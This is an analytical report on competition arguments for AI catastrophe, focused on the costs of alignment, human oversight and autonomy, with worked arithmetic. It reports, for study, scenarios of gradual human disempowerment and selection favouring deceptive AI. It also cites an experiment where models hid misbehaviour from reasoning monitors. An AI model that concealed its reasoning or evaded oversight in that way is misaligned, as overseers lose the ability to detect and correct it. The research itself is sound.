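# How large a competitive penalty for human oversight would arguments for AI catastrophe need?

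## What do competition arguments for AI catastrophe claim?

Researchers on AI risk use "AI catastrophe" to mean human extinction, or a permanent loss of people's power to shape their own future, caused by artificial intelligence. In most accounts, either somebody uses AI to make a weapon, or an AI system with goals its makers never intended deceives them and seizes power. Competition arguments don't require a culprit of either kind and start from ordinary competition among companies, states and armed forces. They claim that competitors who hand their decisions over to AI beat those who keep people in charge, and that after enough rounds of this, people control very little.

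Such an argument depends on the *oversight penalty*, the whole competitive disadvantage an actor faces if it keeps its AI aligned and under human control while its rival does neither. AI is *aligned* when it acts in line with human interests. An *overseen* actor is a firm, state or armed force that keeps people in control of its AI's decisions, and an *unoverseen* actor is one that does not.

### The argument, premise by premise

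The published versions differ in wording and emphasis, but they share a skeleton:

1. AI becomes able to do the work that people now do in firms, governments and armed forces, including the work of deciding.
2. Keeping people in control of that AI, or keeping the AI aligned, costs something that a less careful rival does not pay.
3. Competition turns the cost into lost ground. Overseen actors lose customers, investment or wars to unoverseen ones, and either disappear or copy their rivals.
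4. No law, treaty or private agreement stops this.
5. Control over the economy, the state and the use of force therefore passes from people to AI systems.
6. The result is catastrophic: people die out, or lose for good the means of taking control back.

Premise 2 requires only that human control carry some competitive penalty. Premise 3 requires a penalty large enough to shift market shares or decide wars. The size also matters for premise 4, because firms gain more by evading a rule that puts them at a greater disadvantage. Showing that oversight carries some penalty does not show that overseen actors will lose, which is harder to establish.

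People sometimes make the argument without quantifying any of its steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning in debates about AI risk, records a short example from one speaker, in which competition shapes artificial minds, selection favours the more capable, aggressive or self-replicating ones, these displace biological humans, and the human era ends.

The claim that AI can do the work is an assumption about technology that competition does not support. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual catastrophe scenarios, points out that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that progress in AI continues without interruption. The step from lost control to catastrophe also needs its own defence, because a company can automate its accounts department without disempowering humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a gradual handover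 as permanent disempowerment only if people lose their influence and permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it.

### How selection works

Selection is a change in the shares of different kinds of actor because some kinds grow faster or survive more often, whether or not anyone wants the result. In a hypothetical freight market, half the brokers have a person approve every price before it goes to the customer, while the rest let software quote on its own. If customers take the first reasonable quote, the automated brokers win more orders, earn more and open more branches. Some years later, most freight moves through brokers where no person approves the prices, although no customer asked for that and no broker changed its policy.

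*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes the conditions for such a process from the biologist Richard Lewontin. There must be variation (brokers differ), retention (next year's brokers resemble this year's) and differential fitness (some kinds spread faster than others). None of these conditions requires genes, and neither does the Price equation, which biologists use to track how common a trait becomes. In its simplest form, which assumes perfect retention, the equation sets the change in a trait's average from one round to the next equal to the covariance between the trait and the rate of spreading, divided by the average rate of spreading. The average level of oversight therefore changes slowly if oversight is only weakly linked to growth, and stays the same if there is no link.

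His own example from outside biology is the web browser. Internet Explorer fell behind Google's Chrome technically, users gradually left, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. The case illustrates selection well, but it also shows how much can delay it. Microsoft had protected the weaker product by requiring people to use it for certain websites and keeping them from removing it. Selection eliminated the product but not Microsoft, which survived by building its next browser, Edge, on the technology that underlies Chrome.

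### Three versions of the argument

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, uses this framework to argue that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in the development of AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. In his illustrative story, human overseers check AI outputs carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save effort, and the companies and countries that hold out lose to the rest. He also argues that, unless the people add value, "AI-human groups would fail to outcompete groups composed purely of AIs".

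He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later system, learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but its inner workings were far harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for better performance. However, the gain was large, and the two programs differed more in method than in how closely people supervised them. The example therefore doesn't show whether developers would have given up transparency if keeping it had been only a small handicap.

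Hendrycks offers no measurement of what control costs. The nearest thing is an invented war, in which leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their AI if they give it more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they refrain while the enemy does not. Leaders who believe they are fighting for survival may rationally gamble. But the example sets the oversight penalty at its maximum, certain defeat. Suppose instead that restraint meant a 55% chance of defeat and autonomy a 50% chance. The same leaders would then be accepting a 10% risk of losing control in order to cut their risk of defeat by five percentage points (own arithmetic), and many would decline. Hendrycks half concedes the point in his conclusion, where he writes that the basic conditions for selection leave "only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". He expects high intensity if AI systems adapt quickly,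 if there are many different ones, or if economic or international rivalry is fierce. (The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that people choose which AI systems survive, more as breeders do than as nature does.)

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base their argument less on biology and more on institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. In the United States, labour receives around 60% of gross domestic product. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot neglect them entirely, whereas states that live on oil revenue have been freer to do so. If AI supplies the labour instead, institutions no longer depend on people in this way and have much less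 reason to look after them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that firms with strict human oversight would likely be "at a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. They expect AI to make faster and eventually better decisions about investment and supply, to work without rest, and to be copied for the price of computing power, while human employees take years to train and are covered by labour law. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation "might find themselves at a significant disadvantage" too. The executive summary drops the hedges: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The hedged claims correspond to premise 2 and the summary's claim to premise 3, but the paper gives no figure for how large the disadvantage must be to get from one to the other.

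Kulveit and colleagues treat the premise about rules more fully than Hendrycks does. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax the revenue that AI generates, or restrict what AI may own. They expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and because a country that forgoes the gains while others don't may end up weaker than countries whose people have lost their influence. This is a sensible worry, but it also depends on the size of the penalty, since firms have little reason to cheat on a rule that costs them little.

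*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to armed forces, arguing that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that AI systems should replace human operators because they are faster and potentially cheaper. The paper doesn't estimate the penalty for keeping human operators. It also reports that arms control experts consider adequate human control necessary even where it makes a task less efficient.

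The most concrete version is a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), about software that can manage a company's staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that do not automate heavily "begin to fall behind", so they automate too. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start to trade with each other because they close deals faster that way. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed, and regulators lose track of how the companies produce so much. By the time people agree that the web does not serve them, they depend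 on it and cannot shut it down. It gradually uses up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with different details to show that the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep pace, some countries relax their rules to attract the web's business, and countries with stricter rules either loosen them or "fall behind in significance". He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the group still arrives, with the straggler hurrying to catch up.

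Critch gives no number for how far behind the unautomated companies fall, or how fast. He proposes reducing competitive pressure to "a more tolerable level" and says somebody still has to work out what level is tolerable in any given industry. He is sometimes cited for a figure of 50%, which comes from a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote. That figure is his estimate of the additional probability that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, not of the competitive penalty for oversight.

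A company with aligned AI could automate as thoroughly as the companies in Critch's production web, join the same network of trades, and still use its profits as its human owners wish. Any competitive disadvantage from alignment could come from building an aligned system in the first place, paying people to check its work, or forgoing work that cannot wait for anyone's approval. These disadvantages can differ considerably in size, but Critch's story doesn't distinguish between them.

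### Why no AI has to rebel

The conclusion doesn't depend on an AI system that plots against people in any of the three versions. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that people need not lose influence through a deliberate scheme or a grab for power by AI. Delegating to AI gives companies some of the profit they want, states some of the security, and individuals some of the convenience. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked. An owner who asks for higher profits, gets them, and stops reading the reports has still given up control.

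Hendrycks also argues that selfish behaviour doesn't require malice, and uses a parasite as an example. The lancet liver fluke drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and take in the fluke, but the fluke has no malice towards the ant. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. These systems have behaved selfishly in his sense, because people end up with less control over what goes on inside the machines. Hendrycks expects selection to favour deceptive AI in time, but the process can start without deception.

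For the same reason, neither making each AI system obedient nor involving a person in each decision would be enough to block the argument. Critch describes two countries whose systems monitor each other's arsenals. After a false alarm, the machines retaliate automatically in one version, and human officers with standing orders to retaliate do so in the other. Everyone dies in both. The officers had no real discretion, so a careful version of the argument has to count the competitive penalty for effective human control, not just for requiring a human signature.

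Without a rebelling AI, however, the argument depends more on the size of the competitive penalty. A scheming AI with a decisive advantage would need to win only once, and it might do so even if oversight put actors at almost no disadvantage. If no such AI exists, only the competitive gap between overseen and unoverseen actors pushes people out, so that gap has to be wide enough and last long enough to do so by itself.

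### From "costs something" to "costs enough"

Suppose overseen and unoverseen firms each begin with half of a market, and the overseen firms grow by 2% a year. If the unoverseen firms grow by 2.1%, the overseen firms still hold 49.5% of the market after twenty years. If the unoverseen firms grow by 12%, the overseen share falls to about 13% (own arithmetic). Oversight puts firms at a disadvantage in both cases, but only the second market looks anything like the one Critch describes.

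Real competition is more complicated than this. Firms also differ in their products, locations, managers and luck, and any of these differences may outweigh a modest penalty for oversight. Human checks also catch some expensive mistakes, which could make the penalty smaller than the checkers' wages, or even negative. But the arguments concern AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. If the penalty rises with capability, a low penalty measured on weaker systems would not refute them.

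That leaves three questions. How large must the oversight penalty be before competitors permanently displace actors that keep human oversight? How have people measured the penalty in AI models, workplaces, markets and war? Does it grow or shrink as AI becomes more capable?

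## How do the alignment tax, the cost of human oversight and the autonomy premium differ?

Critch's story treats the disadvantages of building aligned AI, checking its work and forgoing urgent jobs as one. The three differ in size, and each should be compared with a different rival.

The *alignment tax* is the extra cost, or lost performance, of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one built for the same work. One could isolate it by comparing two firms that supervise their AI equally closely and differ only in which system they run.

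The *human-oversight cost* is the wages, delay and added mistakes that come from having people check or approve the AI's work. Reviewers add mistakes when they overrule a correct answer. The comparison is between two firms that run the same AI and do the same jobs, only one of which employs reviewers.

The *autonomy premium* is the extra gain from work that an AI can do only if it acts without waiting for human approval. The rival here runs the same AI without reviewers and also takes jobs that the overseen firm has to refuse. In the earlier freight example, the reviewer's wage for the minute spent approving a price is part of the cost of human oversight, and the order lost during that minute is part of the autonomy premium.

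The oversight penalty is the sum of all three, less what oversight saves by catching errors.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms translate shipping documents for $10 each. The overseen firm translates 1,000 a day. For each document, it spends $2.06 on computing for an aligned model and $1 on a person who reads the translation before it goes out. Its rival runs an unaligned model that costs $2 per document and employs no reviewers. The rival also translates 200 more documents a day for customers who need an answer within seconds. The overseen firm makes a daily profit of $6,940 and its rival $9,600, a gap of $2,660 (all figures are this report's own arithmetic).

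The alignment tax accounts for only $60 of the gap, or six cents on each of 1,000 documents. Reviewers account for $1,000. The other $1,600 is the autonomy premium, because each urgent job brings in $10 and costs the rival $2. Two more firms, each with one of the rival's two habits, show how little the costs have to do with each other:

| Model | Human review | Documents a day | Daily profit | Gap to the most profitable firm |
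|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Yes | 1,000 | $6,940 | $2,660 |
| Unaligned | Yes | 1,000 | $7,000 | $2,600 |
| Aligned | No | 1,200 | $9,528 | $72 |
| Unaligned | No | 1,200 | $9,600 | $0 |

The firm with an aligned model and no reviewers trails by $72 rather than $60 because it pays the extra six cents on the urgent documents too. That gap is less than 1% of the leader's profit. The firm that reviews everything but runs an unaligned model does far worse.

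So far every translation has been correct. If instead 2% are wrong, whichever model produced them, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors at no extra cost, the overseen firm sends out 2 bad translations a day and its rival sends out 24. The $2,660 gap closes if those 22 extra bad translations cost the rival about $121 each.

At that price the two firms earn the same, but review is worth much more on some documents than on others. Reviewing the 1,000 ordinary documents costs $1,000 a day and prevents 18 failures, so it pays for itself once a failure costs more than about $56. The 200 urgent jobs bring in $1,600 a day and cause four failures, so taking them without review is profitable until a failure costs $400. Between those two prices, the most profitable firm would review its ordinary documents and let the AI handle the urgent ones alone. Competition would then favour a mixture that neither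 original firm chose, whereas arguments for catastrophe usually compare full human control with none.

The result also depends on who pays for the failures. If customers bear half the loss and can't recover it, a failure has to cost about $242 before the gap closes. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, Krueger (2023) applies the same reasoning to human extinction. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, so a single developer has too little incentive to pay for it.

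### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk.

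*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One takes every possible shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than one-in-four chance of success. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. He based this on analogies with space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment, so the figure is an informed guess.

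Most of the delays on his list come from building the system: extra code, longer testing, and parts that engineers must be able to inspect. He also lists the need for people to approve the AI's major decisions, which limits how fast it can work. Under the definitions used here, that delay belongs to the human-oversight cost or the autonomy premium. His list therefore mixed these categories before the term was widely used.

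Christiano himself used the term more narrowly. The overview slide in his *AI alignment landscape* (2019) separates the problem of making AI aligned from those of making it competent and of coping with its effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in a comment on the post that the tax applies only to alignment. Shah also hoped that an AI with the right motivation would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions. If so, alignment brings some human approval with it, and firms have to pay people to provide that approval.

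Others have since used the term more broadly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, applies it to safety protocols in general, which it treats as slowing development by taking up computing power and time.

Krueger says he hates the term "alignment tax" because it suggests to him that a developer can pay the tax and get an aligned system, when alignment may fail however much the developer spends. He also objects to talk of a negative tax, meaning that alignment improves performance, because it leaves out the expense of finding out whether a system is safe. His main example is keeping a person in the loop. An AI system might take milliseconds over a step that an organisation now spends weeks discussing, and he expects a developer who waits for the discussion to pay "an incredible cost". Krueger doesn't estimate this cost,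 but most of it would be progress lost while the AI waits, so it is closer to an autonomy premium than to an alignment tax.

### What alignment does to a system

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, further divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* means the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. A *development tax* is the researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback used to align the model. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into a sufficiently aligned one.

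His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions. He roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The work took about nine months, and the team could later do it in three because it had data and code to reuse. Most of the development cost didn't depend on the size of the model. A firm can spread such an expense over all the jobs it does, whereas it incurs a performance tax on each one.

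A lower benchmark score doesn't show how much money the lost performance is worth. Leike therefore asks how much extra computing the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned model's score. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, which is correct if the four come on top of a first attempt. If the first attempt is one of the four, the tax is 30% (own arithmetic).

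Some other writers use a scale on which 100% means that alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness. "A 100% tax" may therefore mean a doubled computing bill to one person and a product that doesn't work to another.

Even on Leike's scale, the importance of a percentage depends on what it is a percentage of. The six cents in the translation example are a 3% tax on computing but only 0.6% of the overseen firm's revenue. A 100% tax would raise computing from $2 to $4 a document and cost that firm $2,000 a day, twice what it pays its reviewers, so the alignment tax is not necessarily smaller than the cost of human oversight. A high percentage can also add relatively little to the total budget, as in Leike's example of AI systems doing the research needed to align their successors. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise it to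 only 11%. For products in competitive markets, though, he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive.

The alignment tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, which are hard to use because nobody has trained them to help. But competition arguments concern rivals that skimp on safety, and such a rival would still train its model to be helpful. The tax could be positive compared with that rival's model, even if it is clearly negative compared with a raw model. Leike also notes that content restrictions and refusals of legitimate requests may add a tax that the customers' preference doesn't reflect.

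### What kind of contest is it?

Which of these penalties matters most depends on how competitors win. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes competitiveness on performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it no later, or not much later, than rivals finish theirs.

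He illustrates the difference with three hypothetical futures. In the first, the first AI to reach a certain level improves so rapidly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project that gets there 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually come to dominate the economy over several decades. The date a system is ready is mostly irrelevant, and the designs that combine good performance with low cost spread furthest. In the third, a few powerful factions struggle for almost a decade, and good strategic advice from AI matters a great deal, while its price matters much less.

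Hendrycks, Kulveit and colleagues, and Critch mostly describe something like the gradual takeover. In that scenario, costs that recur on every job, such as the reviewer's dollar, matter more than a single late start. The two-year delay that Yudkowsky expected could decide a race to be first, but a firm could catch up over several decades.

Kokotajlo thinks the gains from sacrificing things people value may plausibly be small. If so, he argues, people need to worry only where competition over cost and performance is extremely intense. He also notes that long contests give minor differences time to outweigh luck. A gradual takeover is the slowest of his three futures, so it gives a small penalty the most time to affect the outcome.

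### Human labour and human values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive in almost every kind of work once technology is advanced enough. Human values could still compete, because AI systems could do the work on people's behalf.

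The cost of human oversight here means the cost of using human labour to ensure that human values govern decisions. If a human reviewer costs more than the computer, it does not follow that serving the reviewer's values is expensive.

Carlsmith also distinguishes the cost of pointing an AI at a chosen goal from the cost of the goal's own content. The alignment tax as defined here includes both. Better engineering might eliminate the cost of pointing. But an AI that refuses to lie or steal would still be at a disadvantage wherever lying or stealing pays, however perfectly its makers had aligned it. (The rivals that worry him most are those that value nothing but growth.)

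In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks relies on an alignment tax that comes from the content of an AI's instructions. In his story, less responsible companies replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and their AI does better because it has more options. The companies also avoid the cost of human oversight by dropping their checks. Later they give the AI open-ended tasks, such as designing a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, which adds something like an autonomy premium. Hendrycks doesn't separate the three effects, so it's unclear how much of the competitive pressure would remain if engineers eliminated the alignment tax.

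### Aligned without oversight, overseen without alignment

The table above treats alignment and review as separate choices, and in practice either can exist without the other. An aligned AI may not need anyone's approval, and reviewers may approve an unaligned AI's work without noticing anything wrong.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of selection among families of AI systems that compete for resources. An aligned system spends some of its resources on a service to people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on its own replication. Alignment therefore slows a family's growth in normal times, which is a form of alignment tax. But members of a family share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once, and they may then need people to restore them. If people preferentially restore the systems that have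 helped them, a family that mixes both kinds of behaviour can, despite this tax, grow faster in the long run than a purely self-directed one.

That advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems have helped them, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. "Autonomy" in the model means this ability to recover without people, which differs from the extra income a firm earns on urgent jobs. A firm's AI could earn a large autonomy premium and still need human engineers after every breakdown.

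Lo and Zhao also find that control doesn't guarantee alignment. In their model, people restrict the systems they judge to be self-directed, but they sometimes judge wrongly. Strong penalties can then favour systems that merely appear to comply or evade the checks. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it. A firm could therefore pay the whole cost of human review and still be running an unaligned AI.

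### Which cost does each premise need?

Premise 1, that AI can do the work people now do, doesn't depend on any of the three costs. Premise 2, that control or alignment costs something, requires only one of them, as long as the savings from caught errors don't cancel it out. Premise 3, that overseen actors lose ground, requires the total to be large, whichever of the costs it comes from. A customer choosing the cheaper translation doesn't care whether the other firm spent the difference on reviewers or on a safer model.

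Whether premise 4 holds (that no rule stops the process) depends on what the rule would require. In the translation example, a law that required human review of every document would cost the leading firm $2,600 a day, so the firm would have a strong reason to cheat. It would have much less reason to cheat if the law required an aligned model, which would cost it $72 a day.

Control passes from people to AI (premise 5) only if firms gain by removing people, which requires a human-oversight cost or an autonomy premium. An alignment tax alone would push firms towards unaligned AI that people still supervise. Whether the outcome is catastrophic (premise 6) depends more on the alignment tax, because if it is low, firms that remove human reviewers can still use aligned AI. A low tax would weaken premise 6 but not refute it, since Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions that no longer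 need people also applies to obedient AI.

Evidence about one of these costs can easily mislead people about another. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares two simulated economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only assists human workers. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and firms can create more agents by buying computing power. The economy with autonomous agents grows faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6.

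Sytsma's figure of 3.8 points doesn't measure the alignment tax, because he assumes that developers have already solved alignment in the faster economy. It doesn't measure the autonomy premium alone either, because in his slower economy AI isn't allowed to replace workers at all, even with a person approving each step, so the size of the human population limits growth by design. An economy in which AI did the work and people approved the important decisions would probably fall between his two economies. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the possible gains.

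The opposite mistake is to infer from a small alignment tax, measured on a chatbot's test scores, that human control is cheap. In the translation example, eliminating the alignment tax would narrow the daily gap from $2,660 to $2,600. Studies of reviewers' wages can also mislead, because the overseen firm would still trail by $1,660 a day if its reviewers worked for nothing. Nearly all of that gap comes from urgent jobs that never reached a reviewer.

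## How large must the penalty be to decide who wins?

The overseen translation firm earned $2,660 a day less than its rival, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it would still be in business twenty years later. It might pay its owners a little less and carry on, or it might lose its customers within a month. No single size of penalty separates these outcomes. The threshold depends on how long the competition lasts, how many unoverseen actors there are at the start, and whether losing means slower growth, fewer sales or defeat in war. (Figures below that name no source are own arithmetic.)

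### How long does a growth gap take?

Suppose unoverseen actors make up 1% of an economy and overseen ones the other 99%, so that the odds of unoverseen to overseen are 1 to 99. If the unoverseen actors grow faster, and the growth gap *s* stays the same every year, then

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(*s* × *t*)

where e is about 2.718. The two groups are equal in size once the odds reach 1, so e^(*s* × *t*) has to reach 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, which means that the unoverseen actors need 4.6/*s* years. The same method gives the time for other starting shares:

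| Unoverseen share | Gap of 1% a year | Gap of 10% a year | Gap of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 50% | 691 years | 69 years | 14 years |
| From 1% to 50% | 460 years | 46 years | 9 years |
| From 10% to 50% | 220 years | 22 years | 4 years |
| From 50% to 99% | 460 years | 46 years | 9 years |

Actors without human oversight would have to outgrow the others by about 46 percentage points every year (*s* ≈ 0.46) to go from a 1% share to half within ten years. At the mean lead of 3.8 points in Sytsma's simulation, a country that began with 1% of world output would reach half in about 120 years.

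(Strictly, *s* is a gap between continuously compounded growth rates. If growth arrives once a year, the odds multiply each year by the ratio of the two growth factors, such as 1.12/1.02. For small gaps the difference hardly matters.)

The unoverseen share grows slowly at first and fastest when it is near half. If *x* is that share, it rises by roughly *s* × *x* × (1 − *x*) a year, which biologists call the replicator equation. The Price equation gives the same result when the only trait is whether an actor keeps oversight. With a gap (*s*) of 10% a year, a share that starts at 1% rises by a tenth of a percentage point in the first year and by 2.5 points a year when it is near half. It takes 24 years to reach 10% and another 22 to reach half, so someone watching market shares could easily miss the change during the first two decades.

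The calculation fails if the growth gap changes as the shares change. The gap might widen because automated companies trade faster with each other, as in Critch's production web. It might also vanish. In the translation example, only a sixth of the unoverseen firm's documents were urgent. If ordinary customers preferred reviewed translations, unoverseen firms could quickly take the urgent work and then lose their growth advantage. A large growth gap in the early years would then be a poor predictor of the final shares.

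### Losing ground once or every year

A *level cost* lowers an actor's share once, while a *growth cost* lowers it further every year. Suppose two groups of firms each hold half a market, and oversight cuts one group's output by 10%. That group's share drops to 47.4% and stays there as long as both groups grow at the same rate. If oversight instead creates a growth gap of 1% a year, the overseen group's share falls to 47.4% in ten and a half years, 27% after a century and 1% after 460 years.

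A delay usually leaves a project smaller than its rival by a fixed proportion. Suppose a careful AI project is ready two years after its reckless rival, the delay that Yudkowsky expected. If each project's output grows by 20% a year once it starts, the careful one remains 31% smaller than its rival and has 41% of their combined output. If output doubles every year, the careful project has only 20% of the combined output. The same delay therefore leaves the careful project with a smaller share when growth is faster, but its share doesn't keep falling in either case.

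A growing lag is much worse than a constant one. Suppose the rival's output doubles every year and the careful project falls another two months behind each year. The careful project's growth rate is then a sixth lower than its rival's, and its share of their combined output drops from half to 1% in about 40 years.

A cost can also recur without being a growth cost. The translation firm pays its reviewers every day. If its owners would otherwise have spent that money on holidays, the wages make the owners poorer but don't slow the firm's growth. The cost compounds only if the wages use up money that the firm would have invested.

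### How a higher cost slows growth

Take a firm with $100 of capital and $100 of revenue a year. It spends $80 on costs, keeps $20 as profit and reinvests all of it, so it grows by 20% a year. Oversight that adds 5% to its costs raises them to $84, which leaves $16 to reinvest and growth of 16%. The odds of unoverseen to overseen firms then multiply by 1.20/1.16, or about 1.034, each year. Starting from 1% of the market, the unoverseen firms need about 135 years to reach half. (They would need 115 if firms reinvested their profits continuously instead of once a year.)

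A firm's lost growth equals the added cost per dollar of revenue, times its revenue per dollar of capital, times the fraction of profit it reinvests. If both kinds of firm pay out half their profits as dividends, displacement takes about 250 years. If each dollar of capital brings in two dollars of revenue, it takes about 78 years. The same percentage overhead therefore slows the growth of a business that needs little capital, such as a software company, more than that of one that has to build factories.

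This mechanism is also slow. If overseen firms only break even, and so don't grow, while their rivals grow by 20% a year, unoverseen firms take about 25 years to get from 1% of the market to half. To do it in ten years through reinvested profits alone, they would need oversight to add 55% to their rivals' costs, and those rivals would be losing nearly a quarter of their capital every year. A takeover within a decade needs some other source of growth. Investors might move their money to the unoverseen firms, or those firms might grow far faster than 20% a year because they do work that cannot wait for a person's approval.

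The contest can end sooner if oversight costs more than a firm's profit, because the firm then makes a loss. If its profit margin is 20% of revenue, oversight would have to raise costs by 25% to eliminate its profit. If the margin is 3%, raising costs by 5% turns a profit of $3 on every $100 of sales into a loss of $1.85. A firm with $100 of capital for every $100 of annual sales could in principle survive such losses for decades, but its lenders and owners are unlikely to wait that long. A 5% cost increase can therefore close a low-margin firm in a few years, even though it would take more than a century to displace a firm that stays profitable.

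These calculations hold prices fixed and assume that the market never fills up. A firm growing 16% a year for 135 years would end up about 500 million times its original size. Long before that, the market would be full and the firms would be competing for the same customers.

### Passing the cost on to customers

A firm can also raise its price instead of accepting a lower profit. The sales it loses depend on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1% and its rivals don't. If the elasticity is constant, a firm that charges 5% more keeps 1.05^(−elasticity) of its sales. It loses about 9% at an elasticity of 2 and about 62% at an elasticity of 20.

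By itself, a 5% penalty makes the firm lose the customers who care about a 5% difference, while the others stay. The loss grows over time only if lower profit slows the firm's investment, or if the firm needs a large volume of sales to keep its costs down.

The firm would prefer whichever response reduces its profit less. In textbook economics, a firm charging its most profitable price has a margin equal to one divided by the elasticity of demand, so a margin of 20% goes with an elasticity of 5. If such a firm passes on the whole 5%, it loses 22% of its sales and its profit falls from $20 to about $16.45, compared with $16 if it absorbs the cost. Raising the price therefore barely helps, and displacement through slower growth would still take more than a century.

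At an elasticity of 20, the matching margin is only 5%. A firm that absorbs the added cost keeps 25 cents of its original $5 profit, and one that passes it on keeps $1.98. Markets where a small price difference drives customers away also tend to have thin margins, so firms in them have little profit with which to absorb the cost.

To lose half its sales, a firm would have to raise its price by 41% at an elasticity of 2, by 15% at 5, and by 3.5% at 20. If customers regarded the two products as identical and knew every price, any price difference would be enough. We need evidence on real firms to know which of these cases is typical. All of this assumes that the rival's price stays the same. If a rule makes every firm pay for oversight, prices rise together and customers have no cheaper firm to switch to.

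### When strength decides a contest

In a war or a lawsuit, one side can take the whole prize after being only slightly stronger. Economists often describe such contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to win privileges such as a monopoly. As Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes it, one side's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths, raised to a power *m*:

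odds of winning = (own strength / rival's strength)^*m*

The exponent *m* is the *contest decisiveness*. If oversight leaves one side with 90% of its rival's strength, that side still wins 47% of the time when *m* is 1. Its chance of winning falls to 26% when *m* is 10, and to 0.5% when *m* is 50.

*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews an interpretation in which the power measures how noisy the contest is. When the power is near zero, the contest is a lottery in which strength makes no difference. As it approaches infinity, the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer notes that the classic equations of military combat, published by Frederick Lanchester in 1916, are this limiting case. Under those equations, even a penalty of 0.1% loses the war. The war that Hendrycks imagined, in which restraint means certain defeat, is near this extreme.

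Repetition can make a small difference in strength more decisive, because luck averages out over many battles. Suppose a war consists of 101 separate battles, and the side that wins most of them wins the war. A side with a 47% chance in each battle has about a 30% chance of winning the war. With 1,001 battles, its chance is about 5%.

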